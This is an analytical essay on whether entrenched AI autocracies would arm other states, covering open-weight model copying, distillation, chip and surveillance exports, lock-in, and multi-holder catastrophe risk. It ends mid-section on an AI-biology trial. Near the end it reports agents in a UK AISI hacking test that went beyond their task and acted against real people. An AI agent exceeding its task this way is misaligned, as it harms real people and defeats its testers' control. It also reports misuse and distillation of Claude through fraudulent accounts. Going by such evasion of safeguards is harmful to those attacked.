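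In 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that the Tripoli government's forces had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not say whether it had been used in that mode or had killed anyone. The manufacturer said that a person always selects the target. Turkey and Israel both hold contested elections, so autocracies are not the only suppliers in this trade either.

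### A file that anyone can copy

To pass on a model itself, a supplier only has to send a file. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. R1 has 671 billion of them. At about one byte each, they take up some 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and would take about an hour and a half to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Making another copy costs almost nothing, even though training such a model costs millions of dollars.

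The recipient still needs computers. A single server with eight high-end AI chips can run the full model and costs a few hundred thousand dollars, roughly as much as two of the drone kits that Iran sold to Russia. An army that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need many servers and a lot of electricity. DeepSeek also published smaller models that run on a laptop, but they are much less capable.

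Adapting a model to military work takes more skill than running it, but the Chinese military has done it with a foreign model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They trained it on military material to create ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it had no way to stop them.

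Chinese companies have since become leading publishers of open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in their share of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Download figures don't show who uses the models or for what. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's own military and intelligence services.

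Military use of Chinese models abroad is harder to establish. A foreign army can download the weights and run them in secret on a server with no internet connection, so a lack of public evidence would be only weak evidence that no army uses them. In a comparable case, the security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian influence operation that runs a network of fake news sites, was writing its articles with modified versions of Llama on its own servers. It therefore did not depend on Western AI services, which could have closed its accounts.

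Publishing weights is an odd way to arm an ally, though, because the regime's rivals and dissidents get the model on the same day. Kroenig found that governments choose the recipients of sensitive nuclear help to constrain a particular rival. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish, such as attracting developers, but a government that had a model it considered a decisive weapon would probably keep it secret, and could still give the file privately to an ally.

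A private gift would be almost as hard to take back. The ally could copy the file before the supplier changed its mind, and could pass it on while keeping its own copy. By contrast, when Syria allegedly gave Scuds to Hezbollah, it reduced its own stock.

If a supplier instead provides access through a server, the weights stay on its own computers and it can cut off access later. In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that a hacking group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded, and closing the accounts could not recover the stolen data.

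Users can also copy some of a model's capability through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training another one on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this to Claude, exchanging more than 16 million messages with it. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but users can keep running it after they lose access to the original. An autocracy that offered an ally a model as a service would face the same risk.

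### Chips, cameras and engineers

An ally that wants to train its own models, or run them on a large scale, needs hardware. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites a March 2026 Reuters report that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had supplied chipmaking equipment to Iran's military industry. Anonymous American officials said the shipments had begun about a year earlier and that they had no reason to think SMIC had stopped.

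If the report is right, the deal is more like the drone factory that Iran gave Russia than a sale of drones, because the equipment can keep producing chips. It probably won't let Iran make advanced AI chips, which SMIC itself has struggled to make without the best foreign machines. Iran is more likely to use it to make simpler chips for missiles, drones and radios, and would still need materials, spare parts and experienced engineers.

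The largest transfers of AI hardware to autocracies may come from a democracy, the United States. In November 2025 it authorised, with security conditions, sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

A supplier can only partly take back a data centre in another country. If its own companies run the computers, they can lock the customer out. But the host country controls the building and the power supply, and could seize the machines. It would then have working chips with no official support, and would fall behind as newer ones came out. A supplier that rents out computers on its own territory keeps more control, because it can end the contract.

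Surveillance AI is the clearest example of AI that autocracies export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examined international deals for facial recognition and other AI, and found that China was more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest. The study did not find the same pattern in AI exports from the United States. Purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions, though this doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is already becoming more repressive has good reason to buy it.

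These systems may come with people who know how to use them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Ugandan intelligence officers had spent days trying to read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. They then asked technicians from the Chinese company Huawei who worked in their office, and the technicians gained access within two days. Huawei denied the report. If the report is accurate, the officers had the software but needed the technicians' skill to use it.

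The supplier can withdraw its technicians and stop sending updates, but the buyer keeps the cameras, the records and whatever its officers have learned. Such exports add little to a state's ability to project power, but they could help a second regime become an entrenched AI autocracy, which might then supply others.

### A missile, a centrifuge plant and a model

The missiles and centrifuges of earlier decades differ from an AI model in ways that affect who can get them and who can stop it:

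| | Ballistic missile | Centrifuge plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Up to about $5 million for a Scud in the 1980s | Perhaps $100 million, Khan's reported earnings from Libya | Almost nothing |
| Tacit knowledge | Some to fire it, much more to build it | A great deal at every stage | Little to run it, more to adapt it, a great deal to train a better one |
| Physical bottleneck | Engines and guidance parts | Precision parts and uranium | Chips and electricity |
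| Visibility | Ships can be searched, and launches are obvious | Many suspicious purchases; a large site | None for the file; a large data centre is easy to see |
| Recall | Impossible, but stocks run out | The supplier can withhold parts | Impossible for a file; immediate for access through a server |

The nearest historical parallel to a copied model is the Chinese warhead design that reached Libya through Pakistan. Each owner could pass on the drawings and still keep them. But the drawings were only instructions for a weapon that Libya could not have built, whereas a model's weights are the finished product.

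Governments also lose one of their better chances to intervene when AI is sent as a file, because there is no ship to search. American and British officials stopped Khan's centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*, and Spanish sailors found North Korean Scuds on the *So San*. Chips do travel as cargo, so they are the part of an AI transfer that most resembles these nuclear and missile shipments.

Tacit knowledge is harder to compare. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why the United States shared some nuclear safety and security technologies with its rivals but withheld others. A country can share a simple device by explaining the idea, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, so scientists from both countries have to work together closely. Governments are wary of such contact because it can expose secrets, and it seems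 to depend on trust the scientists have already built.

A country can share the idea of a safety technology without sharing the engineering. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, gave a public speech describing the idea of permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. He did this partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. A country that helped another fit such locks to its warheads would have to learn how those warheads work and reveal a good deal about its own.

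RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It suggests that the United States might again want its competitors to be safer out of self-interest, but warns that technical help with safety could also improve China's AI. It considers talks about managing risks and reporting incidents safer.

Ding's argument also implies that an ally given a private copy of a model could have a powerful system long before it had people who could run it safely. A supplier can send a model's full capabilities in an afternoon, but people learn to test it, monitor it and keep it from doing damage largely through experience. Nuclear recipients took longer to face this risk because they had to build up a skilled workforce before they had anything dangerous to control.

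AI might also reduce the need for tacit knowledge in building older weapons. Iran and Libya bought centrifuge designs but struggled to use them, partly because they had too few people to ask. A capable model could answer some of the questions they asked Khan's network. It could not supply the rotors that Libya never received, or practice in running the machines.

An AI model becomes outdated faster than a missile or a warhead. The Chinese bomb design was about 35 years old when Libya got it, and a bomb built from it would still have destroyed a city, while a language model from even a few years ago is weak by current standards. A recipient that wants to keep up with another army needs the next version, which gives the supplier some leverage. That leverage is much weaker if the recipient only needs to complete a fixed task, such as breaking into a computer system that nobody has updated, because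 an old model that can do the task will still be good enough.

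## Whether entrenchment makes a regime a likelier supplier

No entrenched AI autocracy has existed, so nobody can observe what one would supply. The closest evidence comes from governments that resemble one in a single respect, such as having a leader who was secure in office or income that did not depend on the people. Most of this evidence concerns wars and crises rather than arms transfers, and nearly all of it predates modern AI. Applying it to a permanent regime takes some conjecture.

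### Permanent at home, exposed abroad

Most writing about permanent regimes is about whether AI could make one possible, and much less of it is about how such a regime would treat other countries. 80,000 Hours considers *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the most extensive discussion of the first question. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost all the mental work people do, would let an institution preserve its goals exactly and pursue them for millions of years. For example, a ruler could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to continue after the ruler's death. Digital error correction would keep those instructions from changing over time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds other routes to lasting control, including rulers who never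 die, though its author is not very confident that any of this will happen.

Finnveden and his co-authors add the condition that the institution must be able to defend itself against outside threats, for instance because most of the world's major powers set it up together. An autocracy confined to one country has no such protection.

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks totalitarian regimes softened mainly because new leaders lost faith in the system, often after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves. Isolation might therefore preserve the regime for a few generations,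 but not permanently. Caplan adds that this dilemma is weaker for ordinary authoritarian regimes, because their people live well enough that contact with foreigners does the regime little harm.

AI might ease the dilemma by producing new technology at home or by choosing reliable successors. In a summary for Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Two forecasts, both untested, disagree about whether AI would help autocrats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could make non-democratic regimes more stable and powerful, whereas *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the longer term it will make them less secure, by putting people out of work and producing autonomous systems that police cannot intimidate.

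If AI does secure a regime at home, foreign governments become its main remaining threat. The regime might respond by arming its friends, or by giving its enemies no reason to attack.

### Money as a motive and as a means

Isolation leaves a regime with few friends and few legal exports, which helps explain why North Korea sold missiles. Caplan's dilemma gives a poor entrenched regime a further reason to sell. If it relies on AI to control its people, rather than on the informers and paper files of older police states, it will need chips, spare parts and newer models from abroad, and weapons may be the best thing it can offer in return.

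But this argument applies to poor and isolated regimes, and an entrenched regime need not be either. A government that led the world in AI might be extremely rich, in which case it would not need the few hundred million dollars a year that North Korea may have earned from missile sales in its best years.

Oil states offer a partial test of whether wealth makes a regime less likely to arm others. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) studied states whose net oil exports made up at least a tenth of their economy. Between 1945 and 2001, these states started military disputes at almost twice the rate of other states. Oil money goes straight to the government, so a ruler can buy support at home and risks less if a foreign adventure fails. Colgan found no case of an oil state's leader losing power because of one. Libya's Muammar Qadhafi supported at least thirty foreign insurgencies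 and by 2010 had ruled for four decades.

Hadshar describes a similar mechanism for AI. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, the government would no longer depend on taxes from healthy, productive citizens and would have less reason to serve them.

However, oil had little or no effect on its own. The aggressive states were mainly those with revolutionary governments, which were more than three times as likely as other states to start a dispute. Kuwait had about as many people as Libya and at least as much oil and military hardware, but was far less aggressive. Hagerdal (2021) likewise notes that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are deeply autocratic but widely considered defenders of the status quo. The Emirates may not fully deserve that reputation, as they have since been accused of arming a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, which they deny.

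Wealth therefore removes one motive for selling weapons but makes it easier to give them away, and the ruler's aims decide which effect matters more. Oil states are also an imperfect comparison for AI states. They have a strong interest in calm because they depend on exports and keep savings abroad that other governments can freeze. An AI state would lose that reason for restraint if it could produce most of what it needed, but not if it relied on imported chips.

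### Which punishments would still work

A supplier can suffer punishment from abroad, and the resulting hardship or humiliation can turn its own people against it. An entrenched regime is largely safe from this domestic backlash. *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans's study of 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, found that the greater a leader's risk of losing office, the less likely that leader was to start an international crisis. This contradicts a popular theory that insecure leaders start crises to distract the public or rally it behind them. The results suggest that democracies are more peaceful partly because their leaders are easier to remove.

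This is the best statistical support for the idea that entrenchment would make a regime more reckless. But starting a crisis is a public act, while many transfers are secret. Even the safest leaders in the data could still fall, so the result may not extend to a ruler whose risk of losing power is close to zero.

*The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, which covers 1919 to 2001, finds that hawkish leaders start more crises than dovish ones, and that the gap is widest when leaders are safe in office. Security seems to let rulers act on preferences they already have. If so, entrenchment would make it easier for a ruler who wanted to arm foreign movements to do so, and for a cautious one to refuse generals or allies who pressed for it.

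The kind of autocracy matters as well. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) finds that civilian regimes with powerful elites are no more belligerent than democracies, because those elites can hold the leader to account. In personalist regimes, where one person dominates, nobody can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent leader. AI could make a regime more personalist. Hadshar points out that anyone with a large undertaking has had to persuade a large workforce that it is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A ruler with automated ministries and an automated army would have fewer people to persuade. The claim that AI would create more personalist regimes is conjecture, unlike the findings about today's regimes, which rest on data.

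Punishment from abroad would still matter to an entrenched regime. Caplan notes that only crushing military defeat removed the Nazis, and sees every reason to think that Hitler would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. A regime that no longer fears revolt should pay more attention to the dangers that remain. It might therefore ignore sanctions, which work partly by making people at home unhappy, but still fear bombing or invasion. If so, entrenchment would increase transfers that usually bring only sanctions, such as those of drones, surveillance systems and hacking tools. It would do much less to encourage transfers that could bring war, such as giving a militia a nuclear weapon.

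### Policies that nobody reverses

When an ordinary autocracy arms dangerous customers, its rivals have some reason to hope that the next government will stop. Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that foreign policy may shift when a new leader represents different interests, and that democracies are more consistent because their rules leave new leaders less room for change. Their study compares alliances, trade, sanctions and UN votes before and after changes of leader from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Entrenchment would remove a source of policy change that matters more in autocracies than in democracies.

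Weapons may be an exception. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025) used global data from 1950 to 2022 to test whether countries order fewer arms from their existing suppliers after a new leader takes over. Mehrl expected a drop, especially in autocracies where one person holds most of the power, but found no consistent evidence of one. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, for instance, Israel, South Korea and some other suppliers seem to have stopped sending weapons, but Russia and China continued. Mehrl studied new leaders in countries that buy arms, so his results are only indirect evidence about new leaders in countries that sell them. Still, if arms relationships generally survive a change of government, a permanent government adds less to the danger than it first appears to.

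Governments also change their policies without falling. The Soviet, Chinese and Libyan governments all did so on nuclear weapons.

Permanence would also preserve a regime's decision never to share its most dangerous technology, since no election or coup would bring in a leader who disagreed. It would mean fewer handovers of power, too, which can themselves be risky. Research described by Binghamton University finds that authoritarian heirs who take over a fairly secure regime are more likely to look beyond their borders, and that rivals may test them. Escalation becomes less likely as each side learns how far the other will go, and a ruler who stayed for a century would give them plenty of time to learn.

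### Clients and proxies

An autocracy may also supply others to extend its reach. Client states can provide bases, votes and endorsements of its political system, while proxies can attack its enemies and let it deny involvement. Caplan argues that the more independent countries there are, the greater the chance that one will liberalise and make the rest look bad. If he is right, an entrenched regime would also gain from keeping nearby governments autocratic, even those with no military value. It might supply them with surveillance systems and police training at a loss.

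China's exports of surveillance AI to autocracies are consistent with this, although ordinary commerce could explain them just as well.

AI could also make clients less useful. A state with its own automated forces would not need a militia to reach distant targets, and it would avoid the kind of trouble Iran has had with the Houthis, who have their own aims. A militia would still be inexpensive and offer deniability and local knowledge. Nobody has enough experience of automated warfare to say whether states will rely on proxies more or less.

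### Keeping control of what it has

Kroenig argues that strong states have more to lose from armed recipients. An AI superpower that could project power almost everywhere should therefore be among the states most reluctant to supply capabilities that protect the recipient from the supplier. The theory does not cover capabilities that offer no such protection, such as a camera network or a language model two generations behind the supplier's own. Hadshar observes that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that access to the best could become very limited. A state with a large lead could share old models freely while keeping the new ones, so its restraint might apply only to its most advanced capabilities.

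AI might also prevent unauthorised transfers. A government could use it to examine every shipment, payment and copied file, and to replace some of the people who would otherwise know its secrets. Caplan thinks better surveillance would do little to expose the sceptics regimes should fear most, because they keep their opinions to themselves. Smugglers are easier to catch because they need contacts and have to make a delivery. But detection helps only if the ruler acts on it, and Pakistan's rulers were slow to act against A. Q. Khan.

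Automation would create different kinds of leaks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an AI-controlled military would be especially attractive because the attacker could seize control of the weapons as well as disable them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out that even the harshest state cannot threaten a nonhuman system into confessing or complying. A regime that replaced its scientists with AI would have fewer people who might sell its technology, as A. Q. Khan did, but more software that someone might steal or subvert. There is no good basis for estimating which danger would be greater.

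Finally, an AI state could give its allies and proxies access to AI through its own servers and cut them off if they misbehaved. Because of that risk, some recipients will want something they can keep, as Russia did when it bought a drone factory from Iran. A supplier can more easily insist on remote access when the recipient badly needs help and nobody else is offering a copy of a model it can run itself.

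### A ruler with a long future to lose

A ruler who expects to last should be more careful about disasters that could end the regime. Suppose a transfer adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would bring down the regime. A ruler with a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year can expect to last about ten years, and the transfer shortens that by about 1 per cent. If the yearly chance of losing power is only 0.1 per cent, the expected reign is 1,000 years and the transfer halves it.

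The effect almost disappears if the ruler is mortal and does not care what happens afterwards. For a ruler with 30 years to live, a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing power shortens expected rule by only about five months, or between 1 and 2 per cent. The argument therefore depends on a ruler who can live for centuries, a ruler who cares deeply about successors, or the kind of AI-run institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe, and a regime could be entrenched without having any of these.

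A regime that wants to avoid a disaster may also fail to see it coming. Caplan argues that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, since warning of a disaster can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Such regimes are worse at noticing dangers, though they can respond forcefully to those they take seriously. AI advisers might report bad news that officials are afraid to pass on, unless the ruler had trained them to be agreeable.

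### A poor regime and a superpower

These arguments lead to different conclusions for different states. One might be a small, heavily sanctioned autocracy that has copied its surveillance software from abroad and has little to sell besides missiles, drones and the services of capable hackers. Another might be an autocracy that is one of the world's two strongest powers, with its own chips, the best AI models and clients on several continents.

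| | Poor, isolated regime | AI superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Main motive | Money, chips and fuel | Influence, and weakening its rival |
| Likely customers | Almost anyone who can pay | Governments that depend on it |
| Likely transfers | Whatever it has, including complete weapons and copied models | Surveillance, satellite images, older weapons and models |
| Access it can switch off | Little, because it has few servers to spare | A great deal |
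| Likeliest loss of control | The buyer resells the capability | A rival steals it, or a client gets out of hand |
| Nearest evidence | North Korean missile sales | Oil states, and Soviet and Chinese nuclear policy |

The poor regime is the more worrying supplier for any particular item. It has less to lose when a distant country becomes stronger, and it could not afford to run a model for an ally on its own computers, so it would probably hand over the model file itself. But North Korea has behaved much like this without being permanent. Entrenchment would mainly give such a regime more years in which to sell. If it had a 3 per cent chance of falling each year, it would have about a 22 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the chance of surviving would rise to about 86 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the difference matters less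 if the next government would have kept selling.

A poor regime may also have less to offer in future. It would be selling copies of other people's AI models, which buyers might download for themselves. Caplan would expect it to fall further behind each decade, though its older weapons would still work.

The superpower would probably supply far more in total but hold back its most dangerous capabilities. It would be least restrained during an intense rivalry, when arming a rival's enemy looks worth the long-term risk, as it did to Moscow when it helped China in 1958. Hadshar considers whether one country could go further and outgrow all the others combined. A country that kept a monopoly on advanced AI and grew faster than everyone else for long enough might end up with more than 99 per cent of the world's resources, although she sees many complications. A state with that much power would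 have no serious rival to arm others against.

A democratic superpower would have many of the same incentives, since it would also be rich and have a lot to lose from armed recipients. The main difference would be that people in the entrenched autocracy could do little about a reckless decision. Some research on leaders' security in office supports this difference, but nobody has shown that it affects arms transfers.

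### A bloc with one supplier

An autocracy that arms a group of dependent states and stops them from passing anything on falls between these two cases. The Cold War provides a partial model. The Soviet Union gave its Warsaw Pact allies missiles and aircraft that could carry nuclear warheads, but Soviet troops kept the warheads. The United States made similar arrangements with some NATO allies. This strengthened both alliances without creating new nuclear states.

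AI could extend this kind of custody to other weapons. A drone might need a new code from the supplier every month, and the supplier could record what users asked a model on its servers. It could also use AI to watch its clients' ports, payments and laboratories. Members that depended on the supplier for domestic surveillance would find it hard to object. Onward transfer might then be rarer than in a market with many independent sellers, and an entrenched supplier could enforce the rules for longer than a government that might fall. All of this is conjecture except the custody of warheads, which is documented.

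Such a bloc might also last. Caplan thinks that totalitarian states would be more stable if only a few of them divided the world, because their elites would see nothing better abroad. He also takes from George Orwell the idea that hostile regimes help keep one another in power, since each needs an enemy to maintain its people's fervour. But if there were a rival bloc, members could use the competition between the two suppliers to demand weapons without codes, or the model weights themselves.

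Under this arrangement, a flaw in the supplier's software could also disable every member's forces at once or let an intruder control them. If the supplier's regime collapsed, members might gain control of whatever systems they could unlock. A member could also break away, as China did from the Soviet Union around 1960, and keep whatever it had copied or learned.

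## How wider possession changes the risk of global catastrophe

Most transferred weapons do their damage in one region, as the Houthis' missiles did in the Red Sea, but a transfer can still endanger people everywhere. It may increase the number of governments or groups that could start a disaster, deliberately or by accident. If many of them hold the same weapon, the victim of an attack may not know whom to blame, which weakens deterrence. A transfer can also start or widen a war that draws in the great powers, whose own arsenals are far more destructive than anything the supplier provided.

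### A model of more holders

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a simple model to estimate how long a civilisation might last once several parties are able to end it. Suppose that n holders have a dangerous capability, and that each has the same small chance, p, of causing a disaster in any one year. A single holder gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, all of them get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(nT). The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

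1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

Suppose each holder independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in any year. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster over 50 years is 14 per cent with three holders, 18 per cent with four and 39 per cent with ten. With n holders, the chance reaches 50 per cent after roughly 0.7/(np) years, which is about 230 years for three holders and 70 for ten. Nobody has measured p for nuclear weapons, let alone for AI, so these figures only illustrate how the danger grows with the number of holders.

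Sotos considered a much larger number of holders. He found that about 180,000 people had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and used this as a rough measure of how many might be able to exploit some future dangerous technique. With that many holders, a disaster within a century would be as likely as not even if each had only a one in 26 million chance of causing it in a given year. The measure is crude, because publishing on genetics doesn't show that someone could make and spread a weapon. But the calculation shows why people worry more about a capability that individuals can use than one that requires a state.

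### Unequal holders, linked risks and smaller disasters

Some holders are more likely to cause a disaster than others. Nine cautious holders, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of causing one in any year, would together have about a 4 per cent chance of causing at least one over 50 years. Adding one reckless holder with a 1 per cent chance a year would raise that to 42 per cent. A supplier that chooses its customers carefully may therefore add much less danger than one that sells to anybody, even if both have the same number of customers.

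The holders' risks may also be linked. If all ten used the same flawed software, and only that flaw could cause a disaster, either all or none of them would fail. The chance of a disaster would then be about 5 per cent, the same as for one holder, though the disaster would be bigger. Rivalry between holders, however, could make the risk grow faster than in the basic model. Three holders form three pairs and ten form 45, so if the danger came from conflicts between holders, it could grow 15-fold instead of about threefold. That is an upper limit, because most pairs of countries have no serious quarrel.

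If holders are known to have different values of p, survival is slightly less likely than if they all had the average value. Sotos writes that any spread around the same average would have this effect, but if all holders share one unknown value, the uncertainty makes survival more likely. For example, if p were equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 per cent for everyone, ten holders would have a 33 per cent chance of a disaster over 50 years, compared with 39 per cent if p were known to be 0.1 per cent.

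The number of actors that hold a dangerous capability can depend on how easily they can acquire it in secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technology that helps a state build a bomb in secret and technology that helps others detect it. In the model, a lasting advantage for the builders makes each attempt more likely to escape detection and encourages more attempts.

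The largest correction to Sotos's model is for severity. The model assumes that the first disaster ends civilisation, but most real disasters would fall far short of that. If one in a hundred were existential, the chance of an existential catastrophe over 50 years would be 0.15 per cent with three holders and 0.5 per cent with ten. The seven extra holders would add about a third of a percentage point, compared with 25 points for disasters of any size. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also separates pandemics by severity. To match the predictions of skilled forecasters and of specialists, it assumes that only 12 to 16 per cent of pandemics that kill at least 1 per cent of humanity would go on to kill 10 per cent. It treats extinction as a further, separate step.

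### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

The model also assumes that p stays the same as the number of holders grows. If each holder became more careful because the others were armed, wider possession might not raise the risk. For ten holders to be no more dangerous than three, p would have to fall by 70 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.03 per cent a year.

The spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He thought that countries go to war carelessly when they expect an easy victory or a bearable defeat, and that they often misjudge which side is stronger. Nuclear weapons make such misjudgements less likely, because a leader only has to see that the country could lose several cities if it attacks. A country that can threaten such retaliation also has less need to conquer territory for its own protection.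 Waltz did not think unstable governments would weaken this effect much, because building a bomb takes years of steady administration, which they find hard, and a faction in a civil war would have little reason to use one.

The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* describes the world Waltz imagined as one with layers of safeguards. Even if deterrence failed, he expected both sides to fire very few warheads and then stop.

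Waltz limited this argument to the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which he considered fortunate because rapid change can be unsettling. He expected the world to have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states someday, and 45 years later it has nine.

Waltz's best-known critic, Scott Sagan, agrees that leaders have good reasons to be careful but doubts that their armed forces will always act accordingly. Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* (2003), his half of a book he wrote with Waltz, lists three requirements for stable deterrence. States must not attack a rival while it is still building its first weapons. Each side needs forces that can survive a surprise attack and strike back. Weapons must not go off by accident or be used without authorization.

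Sagan tests these requirements mainly on the United States, which should be a hard case for his argument because civilians firmly control its military. In the early 1950s senior American officers repeatedly recommended war with the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal, and Presidents Truman and Eisenhower refused. The air force's plan for a crisis was to move its bombers to overseas bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed, and it changed the plan only after civilian analysts from RAND appealed to the responsible officers' superiors. Navy leaders resisted putting ballistic missiles on submarines, which became the safest part of the arsenal.

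He expects other countries to do worse, because many would-be nuclear states have military governments, or civilian rulers who fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty over competence. An autocracy's clients would often have such governments. But civilians overruled the officers in his American examples, and Soviet leaders overruled their military when it prepared to attack China's nuclear sites in 1969. His evidence shows that armed forces have dangerous habits more clearly than it shows how often those habits lead to war.

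India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, are a harder case. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan asks whether the tests would bring stability or nuclear war. So far they have brought neither. The two countries fought in Kargil in 1999 and exchanged missile and air strikes in 2025, but neither has used a nuclear weapon. This record could be cited in support of both Waltz, because the fighting stayed non-nuclear, and Sagan, because nuclear weapons did not prevent it.

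Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. The formula follows the same logic. But a nuclear exchange between two states with small arsenals could prove Waltz wrong without being an existential catastrophe. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks that theories of rational deterrence leave out important parts of the problem, and that several simultaneous regional nuclear rivalries could be harder to manage than the Cold War was.

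Waltz is probably right that nuclear weapons make leaders more cautious about attacking one another. But fear of retaliation does much less to prevent accidents, so p could fall by 70 per cent only if accidents were a small part of the risk to begin with. Sagan gives good reasons to doubt that they are.

### Weapons that work by stealth

Waltz's optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons applies poorly to pathogens, cyber capabilities and AI models. His argument depends on everyone knowing who has the bomb and what it would do. A secret pathogen deters nobody, and a government that reveals how it can break into a rival's computers gives the rival a chance to fix the flaw. Leaders would find it hard to compare such capabilities, so the miscalculations that Waltz thought nuclear weapons had removed could return. Retaliation is also less certain when a victim cannot trace the attack. Waltz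 was also counting on weapons spreading slowly, but a copied AI model can reach a new holder in an afternoon.

Sagan's argument applies only partly to these capabilities. The owner of a file can easily ensure that it survives an attack by keeping copies in several places. A preventive attack also makes less sense, though a rival might still bomb a laboratory or a data centre. His concern about accidents applies fully and may even be more serious here, because a nuclear accident usually stays where it happens, while an escaped pathogen can spread round the world. Sotos cites as a precedent the flu pandemic of 1977 and 1978, which involved a virus that a laboratory had preserved.

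AI agents have already caused a smaller accident of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave agents internet access so they would have the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. Few governments know more about testing AI safely, so a client state that had just received a powerful model would be unlikely to do better.

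### Which capabilities could threaten humanity

Dangerous capabilities differ in how directly their spread could threaten everyone. In the table they run from the least to the most direct threat:

| Capability | How its spread could threaten humanity | What one more holder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones and missiles | Only by starting or widening a war between great powers | Mostly regional damage |
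| AI-driven hacking | By disrupting essential services in many countries, confusing military warning systems, or stealing something worse | Little on its own, since many states can already hack |
| Nuclear weapons | Through a war that spreads to the largest arsenals | A new rivalry and a new source of accidents |
| AI help with biological weapons | Through a contagious disease that spreads without further help | Another possible source of a worldwide disaster |

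No plausible number of drones and missiles could kill most of humanity, so they could add to existential risk only through great-power war. Toby Ord thinks such war accounts for one to two percentage points of existential risk this century. If transferred weapons caused a twentieth of that, they would account for 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points. The twentieth is a guess, but it would have to be much larger for drone exports to rank among the main threats to humanity.

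A new nuclear state can destroy cities, but it usually has too few warheads to threaten civilisation directly. Sotos counts only about two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A small arsenal endangers the rest of the world mainly because it could draw those two countries into a war. Hacking is harder to rank. It would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons if an intruder could trigger a launch or seize control of an automated army, but nobody has shown that a client state could do either.

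The number of holders matters most clearly for biological weapons, because a pathogen could spread across borders without any great power getting involved. Evidence on whether AI helps people make these weapons is mixed.

### How much AI helps with biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best AI models of the time, without some of the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet.
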